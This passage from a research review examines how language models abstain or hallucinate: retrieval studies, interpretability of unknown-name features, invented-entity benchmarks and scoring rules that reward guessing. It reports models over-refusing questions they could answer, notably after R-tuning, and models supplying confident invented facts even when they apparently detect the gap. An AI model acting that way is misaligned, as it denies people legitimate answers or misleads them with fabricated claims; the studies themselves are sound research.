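They then gave the same 115 questions and contexts to five models. When the context was sufficient, 3 to 25 percent of the replies were wrong. When it was insufficient, the models abstained on 50 to 73 percent of the questions and answered 15 to 40 percent wrongly. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions. Its last two columns apply the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts one point for a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.5 and three points at a threshold of 0.75.

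| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score: wrong costs 1 | Score: wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 35 | 16 | 48 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 35 | 21 | 38 | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 27 | 30 | 28 | −32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53 | 41 | 21 | 32 | −10 |
| Gemma 27B | 50 | 31 | 34 | 16 | −52 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more right answers than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash but scored lower when each wrong answer lost a point. When each wrong answer lost three points, only GPT-4o scored better than a system that always abstains. These scores do not fully test behavioural calibration, because nobody told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models date from mid-2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

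In one comparison, retrieval made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 19 percent with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84 to 52 percent, and GPT-4o's only from 34 to 31 percent. Some of this decline is desirable, since retrieval is meant to make more questions answerable. But the models also answered when the passages did not settle the question, as the wrong answers in the table show. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may raise a model's confidence.

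Strictly speaking, these errors come from unmarked gaps, because the models received the passages but not the human labels. If each model abstained whenever the label was "insufficient", Gemini 1.5 Pro would answer 62 questions instead of 88, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted would rise from 66 to 85 percent. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its score would rise from 28 to 44. GPT-4o's score would fall from 48 to 44, because it gave 12 right answers and only 8 wrong ones when the context was insufficient.

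A model can be right without sufficient context because it remembers the answer from training, fills in a missing step or guesses correctly on a yes-or-no question. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context. Because abstaining on all of these would lose those right answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficient-context label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and abstained only when the combined score was too low. For most levels of coverage, this raised accuracy on the questions attempted by up to about 10 percentage points over using the model's estimate alone. The label made no difference for Gemma 27B on Musique, the hardest set.

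Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 Musique questions with retrieved passages. In one version, they replaced the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". The trained model abstained on 2 percent of test questions, down from 12 percent before training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59 to 75 percent. Training only on real answers had eliminated abstention, so the 400 examples had some effect, but not enough to restore the original rate. The training runs were also unstable, and this result does not rule out a better training method.

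### When every passage is irrelevant

Models can also decline too many questions. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that irrelevant passages can make a model decline questions it could have answered from memory. In their example, a model can give the closing date of the 2022 Winter Olympics by itself, but replies "I don't know" after reading about a bobsleigh event at the same games.

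The study used simple factual questions, and its main experiments tested LLaMA-3.1-8B in English and Qwen-2.5-7B in Chinese. The researchers first asked each question many times without passages to find out whether the model could usually answer it. They then added ten passages, either all irrelevant or including some that contained the answer. They measured confidence as the share of 16 replies that agreed with the most common answer.

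Excluding refusals, the Brier score for LLaMA's answers was 0.13 without passages, 0.19 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.03 when one of the ten was relevant. Qwen's scores were 0.25, 0.26 and 0.08. Because these scores depend on how many answers are right, a constant forecast is a useful comparison. With one relevant passage, Qwen was right 86 percent of the time, and a constant forecast of 86 percent would have scored about 0.12, worse than the model's 0.08. With only irrelevant passages, 17 percent of Qwen's attempted answers were right, and a constant forecast of 17 percent would have scored about 0.14, much better than the model's 0.26. Agreement among replies was therefore informative when the store contained the answer and misleading when it did not.

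Without passages, Qwen refused 3 percent of questions, and none that it could usually answer. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 36 percent, and about half of those refusals were appropriate. Random refusals would have been appropriate about as often, because the published rates imply that Qwen could answer about half the questions by itself.

The researchers also trained Qwen to refuse in several ways. R-tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In-context fine-tuning also adds passages to the training questions. When all the passages were irrelevant, the model learned to answer from memory if it could and to refuse otherwise. When they were all relevant, it learned always to answer. In the table, good replies include both right answers and appropriate refusals, and over-refusal is the share of questions the model could answer by itself but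 refused. The Brier score here accounts for refusals.

| Training | Good replies, ten irrelevant passages | Over-refusal | Brier score | Good replies, one relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 36% | 0.33 | 86% |
| R-tuning | 46% | 68% | 0.41 | 83% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 62% | 27% | 0.22 | 79% |
| In-context, relevant passages | 40% | 0% | 0.20 | 83% |

R-tuning produced more good replies to irrelevant passages but worsened both over-refusal and the Brier score. The model that learned to always answer had the best Brier score of the four and never refused. Better abstention did not mean better confidence scores here, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Every kind of training also reduced good replies when a relevant passage was present. The model trained on irrelevant passages refused 23 percent of those questions, even though the store had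 the answer.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's confidence with and without the passages. If the model was confident without them, the system could rely on memory. It considered abstaining only when neither memory nor the passages seemed to support an answer. With ten irrelevant passages, this method reduced the untrained model's over-refusal from 77 to 28 percent compared with a single threshold, and raised the share of good replies from 44 to 52 percent. The researchers call this setting idealized because every search failed, whereas real searches sometimes succeed.

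The two studies also differ on what a model should do when a search fails. Joren and colleagues told the models to use only the search results, but still counted a correct answer from memory as correct. Zhou and colleagues counted a refusal as a mistake if the model could have answered from memory. A law firm that wants every statement to come from its own files would prefer a refusal, while someone looking up the date of an Olympics would prefer an answer from memory.

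### Models that recall almost nothing

One way to stop a model from filling gaps from memory is to train it on text that gives it few facts to memorize. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in the training text with codes. "Barack Obama was born in" might become "Person74 was born in". The codes changed with each document, so the model could learn how sentences about birthplaces work without learning where Obama was born. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the passages supplied with it with codes, then restores the names in the model's answer.

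The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in this treatment of names. Without passages, an ordinary model with three billion parameters correctly answered 40 percent of questions on LAMA, a test of simple facts, and its counterpart answered 4 percent. The method works much less well on a finished model. After further training on text with codes, an ordinary model's average accuracy without passages fell only from 34 to 29 percent.

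The table compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The first two rows use questions from Natural Questions and passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The other rows come from a separate test in which the models answered from supplied text and their confidence was the probability of the first token.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
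| Abstention with retrieved passages | 11% | 19% |
| Average calibration error | 11.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Replacing names moderately improved both forecast calibration and discrimination. Randomly hiding words or swapping names for other names helped much less, which suggests the benefit doesn't come just from damaging the text.

The higher rate of abstention doesn't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. A test on LAMA after training to abstain is more informative. Among the models with three billion parameters, the ordinary model was right on 55 percent of the questions it attempted and its counterpart on 76 percent, while both were right on about 30 percent of all questions. The counterpart therefore attempted fewer questions but got about as many right.

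This approach addresses the problem of models ignoring marked gaps, because a model that has memorized little has less to substitute for a missing passage. It does nothing about false passages, and it makes the system more dependent on the search. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may do better when the search fails completely. They also trained every model further on the type of question used in each test. They used at most 20 billion tokens and don't know whether the effect would hold in commercial models, which train on trillions.

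### Certificates of ignorance

Other researchers have tried to make a model describe its gaps in a form that a program can use. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-14B to respond to difficult questions with a structured record. The record describes the missing connection between two fields, lists the concepts needed, suggests a search query, and gives the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it lacks the answer. A program could send the query straight to a search engine.

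To create questions, Sahoo had the same model combine pairs of existing questions from seven fields, such as biology and economics. This produced 7,347 questions that were supposed to be beyond any expert in a single field. The reward for a certificate was

0.5 × search score + 0.3 × concept score + 0.2 × format score.

The search score measures how closely the words of the suggested query match a reference list of concepts. The concept score reaches its maximum of 1 when the certificate lists three concepts, even if they are wrong, and the format score is 1 if a program can read the certificate. A readable certificate with any three concepts therefore earned 0.5 even if its search query was useless. The stated confidence did not affect the reward, so training did not directly encourage the model to make it accurate.

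On 735 new questions, over 99 percent of the certificates had a valid format, and nearly all listed enough concepts. But the search queries averaged only 0.18 out of 1. Sahoo also compared the model's outputs on 100 questions before and after training, measuring their word overlap with the reference concepts. The score rose from 0.0421 to 0.0436, and only 27 of the 100 outputs improved.

All 735 questions came from the set that Sahoo had built to be unanswerable, so a model that issued a certificate for every question could have done just as well. The test with invented microbes has the same weakness. Nobody checked that the questions were beyond the model, either. A question that combines biology and economics may have a well-known answer, so some questions could have been wrongly marked as unanswerable.

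A better test would include questions that the model can answer. Suppose the model issued certificates for 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones. A certificate would be right 90 percent of the time if half the questions were unanswerable, but only about a third of the time if one in 20 were. Researchers would also need to test whether the stated confidence is calibrated. Finally, they would need to run the suggested searches and count how many produced a correct answer, which Sahoo leaves for future work.

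## Whether language models carry an internal signal of not knowing

A certificate of ignorance is useful only if something inside the model differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Otherwise, training could teach the model the format of a certificate but not when to issue one. Researchers have looked for this difference since at least 2022, first by asking models about their own answers and later by reading and altering their internal activity.

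### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models. One of their measures is P(True), the probability that a model assigns to one of its own answers being right. After the model answers a question, the researchers give it the question and answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

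With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50 percent were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. On questions with short answers, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

This calibration depended on the question format. The largest model was well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration fell.

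P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. To train a model to estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues asked the model each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

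After training on trivia, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 percent to a question about which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78 percent, although the training questions had come without articles.

The table shows how well P(IK) worked on other tasks. The broader training covered the first four tasks but not GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

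| Task | AUROC: trained on trivia | Brier: trained on trivia | AUROC: broader training | Brier: broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia had excellent discrimination but badly calibrated probabilities, and adding arithmetic to its training mostly fixed the calibration. On story completion, it was badly calibrated and also had little discrimination. It gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 percent. Broader training helped even on the word problems, though it changed the model from mostly underconfident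 to overconfident on them. A developer who tests such a classifier only on the kind of question it was trained on would therefore overestimate how well it detects gaps elsewhere.

P(IK) might also measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design but trained on different text. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46 percent and B's was 41. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 41 percent and B's was 48. Each model's score therefore contained some information about its own knowledge, but the gaps were only five and seven points.

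### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

P(IK) shows that training can extract a signal, but not whether an ordinary model already uses one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal in the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates this list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to recognizable properties of the text.

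The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between. They recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for known names was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, and its score for unknown names was the reverse. To find features that generalize across the four types of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four.

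The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". This evidence is correlational, so a feature could track unfamiliar names without affecting what the model does with them.

Ferrando and colleagues then added the unknown-name feature to the activity of the smaller model's chat version. The model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model so that no layer could produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

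These interventions were strong, adding a pattern about twice the size of the model's usual activity at those layers. Their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the effect comes from how models recall facts. Early layers gather the pieces of a name at its last token. Later, components called attention heads extract facts from that position and move them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Some of these heads attended much less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, so the feature interferes with recall as well as encouraging refusal.

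The researchers found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features changed refusals in the chat model. A base model can therefore have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar before it is trained to say "I don't know", and post-training seems to have reused that signal.

The signal had little influence when the researchers asked directly about knowledge of a name. Asked "Are you sure you know" a certain player or film, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding either feature moved these replies in the expected direction, though the known-name feature had only a slight effect.

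### A default refusal and a half-familiar name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They concluded that it has "'default' circuits that cause it to decline to answer questions" (quoted in VentureBeat). A question about something familiar activates features that inhibit these circuits, so the model can answer.

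An invented mayor, Helen Marsh, appears in hundreds of news reports about local elections in a language model's training text. Only one of them gives her birthday, and the model has not retained it. A user asks when she was born.

1. The name is familiar, so it activates the features for known entities.
2. These features inhibit the default refusal.
3. The model has no birthday to recall, but the question calls for a date, so it spreads its probability over many dates.
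4. The program draws one of them, and the user sees an ordinary-looking birthday.

If the user had asked about a stranger, the first step would have failed and the refusal would have stayed in place. The error occurs because the circuit responds to the person, but the user asked for one particular fact about her. The partial completeness assumption causes a similar error in a knowledge base. VentureBeat describes the same type of failure, in which the model recognizes an entity but lacks the specific fact.

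*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* supports this account by tracing part of the path from a prompt to a reply, which suggests a mechanism, and then testing that mechanism by disturbing the model's activity. However, the results describe one model, and a mechanism that explains some hallucinations may not explain most of them.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

A name can be familiar to a model when the answer to a question about it is not, so it matters whether models' confidence in an answer also affects their behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

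In Phase 1, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. GPT-4o got 64 percent right. Its raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them using a separate set of questions. With only one competing option, a raw probability of 99 percent became about 75 percent. The rescaled confidence had an average calibration error of about five points and an AUROC of 0.90.

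Phase 2 added a fifth answer option, which let the model abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, and its confidence from Phase 1 predicted which ones. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining from 50 to about 38 percent, but would lower a 90 percent chance only to about 85 percent. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

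This result is correlational, and the abstentions were not very selective. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 64 to 69 percent. Assuming it kept its original choice whenever it answered, it abstained on about 53 percent of the questions it had got right in Phase 1 and 63 percent of those it had got wrong. A fixed cut-off on a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.90 should have separated right from wrong answers much better.

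Phase 3 tested causation in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity on 25 questions where its best answer had a much higher probability than the option to abstain, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where the gap was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity or subtracted it from that activity on 500 other questions. The change was at most 6 percent of the size of the model's usual activity, a much smaller intervention than the one in Gemma 2.

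| Intervention | Abstention | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without any intervention, Gemma abstained on 28 percent of questions. The experiment clearly shows that this internal pattern influences abstention. It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in being right, because the researchers defined it partly by the probability of the option to abstain. They calculate that two-thirds of the effect came from probability shifting between that option and the real answers. But the model chose whichever option had the highest probability, so this shift is almost the same as the decision it is meant to explain.

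The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. When the model was pushed towards low confidence, 59 percent of its answers were correct. When it was pushed towards high confidence, it answered more questions and got about half of the additional ones right, assuming it kept the answers it gave under the low-confidence push. The questions it had declined were therefore only slightly harder for it than those it had answered.

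In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which comes close to a test of behavioural calibration. All four models responded to the threshold, but they did not always switch from answering to abstaining at the right point. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 percent, but in the fitted model it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46 percent. When its confidence was 95 percent, the two were equally likely at a threshold of about 73 percent.

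The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions at most thresholds. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100. These results show that models can use confidence to abstain, but a developer can't assume that a sensible instruction will make them do so.

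Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its Phase 1 answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. These verbal ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the rescaled probabilities did. But they helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Abstention therefore depends partly on a self-assessment that is less accurate than the probabilities.

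The researchers found a common source for both measures in Gemma's activity just before it answered. A simple probe of that activity could predict much of the variation in the probabilities and a smaller part of the variation in the verbal ratings. Gemma thus has an internal state that helps control whether it abstains, but on these questions that state separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59).

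### Questions about things that do not exist

If models reliably detected unfamiliar names and acted on the signal, they would decline questions about invented ones. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with more than 60,000 invented terms and names.

A program made new terms by joining parts of existing words and substituting the result for a word in a real term. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". It made new names by combining common patterns with rarer words, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". The researchers kept only the results that had no exact match in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. This relies on a closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the collection does not exist, so a few of the concepts may be real.

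Each model answered questions about whether a concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the abstentions, and every other reply counted as a hallucination. In a check on 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The newest of the 21 models date from 2025. The table shows hallucination rates for some of them.

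| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? | Names: where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 4% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 8% | 24% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% | 85% |
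| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% | 4% |

GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, almost never accepted an invented name as real when asked directly whether it existed. When the question assumed the name was real, the model supplied a place about two-thirds of the time. Both figures cover only the replies in which it finished reasoning. The model could detect the problem but answered anyway, so it appears to have had a signal that it didn't use. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29 percent of the invented names even when asked directly, so many of its errors may come from failing to detect the gap. Jung and Gonen measured replies, not internal activity, so their results cannot settle which explanation is right.

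Larger models sometimes did worse. Llama 3 70B gave a meaning for 51 percent of the invented terms, about twice the rate of Llama 3 8B. Some low rates also reflect general caution. Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models did well on invented terms, but they were among the models that declined more questions about common, real ones.

The rates for questions about meaning may be somewhat too high. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", includes the name of a real drug, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. A model that gave this explanation could be marked as hallucinating. Questions about dates and places are less open to such interpretations.

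Abstentions can contain errors too. Jung and Gonen checked 64 by hand and found false claims about related subjects in 11. They also noticed that web search often helps chatbots decline to answer, probably because the search finds nothing. This improves the system's replies but doesn't show that the model itself has detected a gap in its knowledge.

### Familiarity, expected correctness and knowledge of a gap

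Familiarity has the strongest support of any internal state in these studies, because adding or removing its features changes whether a model refuses. But unfamiliarity is not the same as knowledge of a gap. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles from after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown names were active more often on these too. The features therefore respond to real songs as they do to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men", whereas a curated store with separate marks could give a different reply for each. Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern in replies. Across models and types of question, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.76) but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32).

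Expected correctness is more specific because it concerns a particular question or answer. P(IK) estimates it, but a model can answer correctly without knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers at random is right about three times in four, so a well-calibrated P(IK) would be about 75 percent even though the model used no knowledge of which numbers are composite.

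Another feature that Ferrando and colleagues found, in the chat version of an older Gemma model with two billion parameters, comes closest to signaling a gap in the model's knowledge. On questions the model attempted, the feature's activity just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This suggests that the model connects its own likely errors with a general concept of something unknown. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not report changing the feature to see whether the model would then abstain.

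The models in these studies, all from 2025 or earlier, had internal signals of unfamiliarity and of likely error, and some of those signals affected their replies. The claim that a language model cannot represent not knowing is therefore too strong. But none of the experiments shows a model distinguishing a birthday it has not learned from one that nobody recorded. Helen Marsh's birthday would be a harder test than an invented name, because the model would have to recognize her and still detect that this one fact was missing.

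## Whether scoring and training discourage "I don't know"

GPT-OSS almost never accepted an invented name as real when asked directly whether it was, but it often supplied a place for such a name when the question assumed it existed. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up training and releasing models that guess because most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". This could explain behaviour like GPT-OSS's.

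The arithmetic behind this explanation is simple, but showing that the explanation accounts for what models do is harder. Several research groups have tried to test this by changing the scoring rule in the prompt or the reward in training.

### Why guessing wins

Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

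p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and the expected score for abstaining is 0. At least one plausible reply must have some chance of being right, so guessing always beats abstaining. This is true whatever the model's probabilities are, which means that even perfect forecast calibration gives a model no reason to abstain.

Under binary grading, a model that guesses at 3,650 birthdays it has not learned can expect about ten points and 3,640 errors, and it will rank above an otherwise identical model that declines to answer. Binary grading also favours precise guesses such as "30 September", because a vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn" earns no point even when it is true.

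Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models from 2025. Their figures come from GPT-5's system card, the test report OpenAI published with the model. The test was SimpleQA, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes as a benchmark of short, fact-seeking questions.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
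| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted accuracy | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model could have scored higher than o4-mini by guessing on the questions it declined, even if only one guess in 25 had been right.

### The tests that developers use

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks for binary grading. Nine use it and give no credit for abstaining. They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two mathematics tests, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass automatic tests. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, but judging by the grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination. In several of the ten, a language model decides whether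 an answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer may occasionally earn a point.

Ravikumar finds the same pattern in four older benchmarks. Two of them offer four options per question, so blind guessing earns about a quarter of the points. Ravikumar also cites an audit of one of these two, MMLU, that found errors in about 6.5 percent of the questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model can earn the point only by giving the same wrong answer.

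These surveys show what the tests reward, but not how those rewards affect models. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but claim that developers choose training methods and finished models partly by their scores. Ravikumar describes a more direct effect. Developers sometimes use a benchmark's own training questions for reinforcement learning and reward only a correct final answer, so the scoring rule shapes the model during training.

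Kalai and colleagues think a developer would achieve little by adding a hallucination test to the existing benchmarks. A model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every accuracy test, and one hallucination test cannot make up for that. They contrast this with a chatbot's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly", which a single test can correct because dropping the word does not affect any other score. They therefore want the organizers of the existing benchmarks to change the scoring.

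### The threshold rule

The scoring rule behind behavioural calibration deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 as the best way to decide when to reject a case instead of classifying it. The table shows the expected score for an answer at three probabilities of being right.

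| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 95% chance | 80% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

(The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A cost of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

The average score over a whole test also has a simple form:

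score = coverage × (attempted accuracy − t) / (1 − t).

A system that always abstains scores zero, and another system beats it only if its attempted accuracy is higher than t. Neither OpenAI model in the SimpleQA comparison would score above zero at any of the three thresholds. With a penalty of 1 point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lose 4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would lose 51. With a penalty of 3, they would lose 56 and 201. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, because neither was told that errors would be penalized.

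Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. If it is hidden, a model that often abstains does best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does best under others, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models were not given. With a stated threshold, one model can do best at every setting. Some school examinations work this way. The American SAT, for example, used to deduct marks for wrong answers and stated this in its instructions.

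Researchers write the rule in different ways. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues give one point for a right answer, t for an abstention and nothing for an error. Subtracting t from each gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, and dividing these by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the version in the table. The best decision is the same in all three, but the size of the gaps between systems changes. At a threshold of t = 0.9, a one-point gap in the last version is a tenth of a point in the other two.

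### Telling a model the rule

The *Nature* version uses the term "open rubric" for a question that comes with its scoring rule. At a threshold of 0.75, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75 percent and adds that an abstention counts as 75 percent correct. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models, which abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a system that always abstains. By the formula above, fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave at 0.75 were right, and fewer than 90 percent at 0.9.

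The four models abstained more at higher thresholds, as behavioural calibration requires, but their scores show that they still gave too many wrong answers. Moon set out to separate the possible reasons. To follow a stated threshold, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A model could fail at any of these steps, and a prompt could make it abstain more without improving the estimate or the comparison.

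Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at three stages of post-training, on 1,000 short questions. With the wording from *Nature* and a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored below a system that always abstains. On 500 of the questions, Moon also added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on those questions. The last three rows are larger models that Moon tested in a more exploratory way.

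| Model | No rule | Rule, t = 0.5 | Rule, t = 0.9 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.5 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4% | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

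The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less when errors were penalized more heavily. On average, they treated 13.5 percent of the questions inconsistently, for instance by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. A model that follows the rule cannot do that if its estimate of its chance of being right stays the same, although the stated threshold might itself have changed that estimate.

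Other wording changes also affected abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention ranged from 10 to 35 percent across two paraphrases of the same rule. A line that permitted abstention without setting a threshold produced 55 percent. An evaluator who saw only the jump from 20 to 91 percent at the 0.75 threshold could easily conclude that the extra line had made the models follow the rule.

Moon found that the models, on average, barely followed the threshold even when told the probability that their answer was correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer to a question, stated that probability, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80 percent, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged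 0.04. Decisions in two of the families depended partly on the model's own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test isn't a pure measure of whether models can apply a rule. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but raising the threshold barely changed how often it abstained when it had to estimate its own chances.

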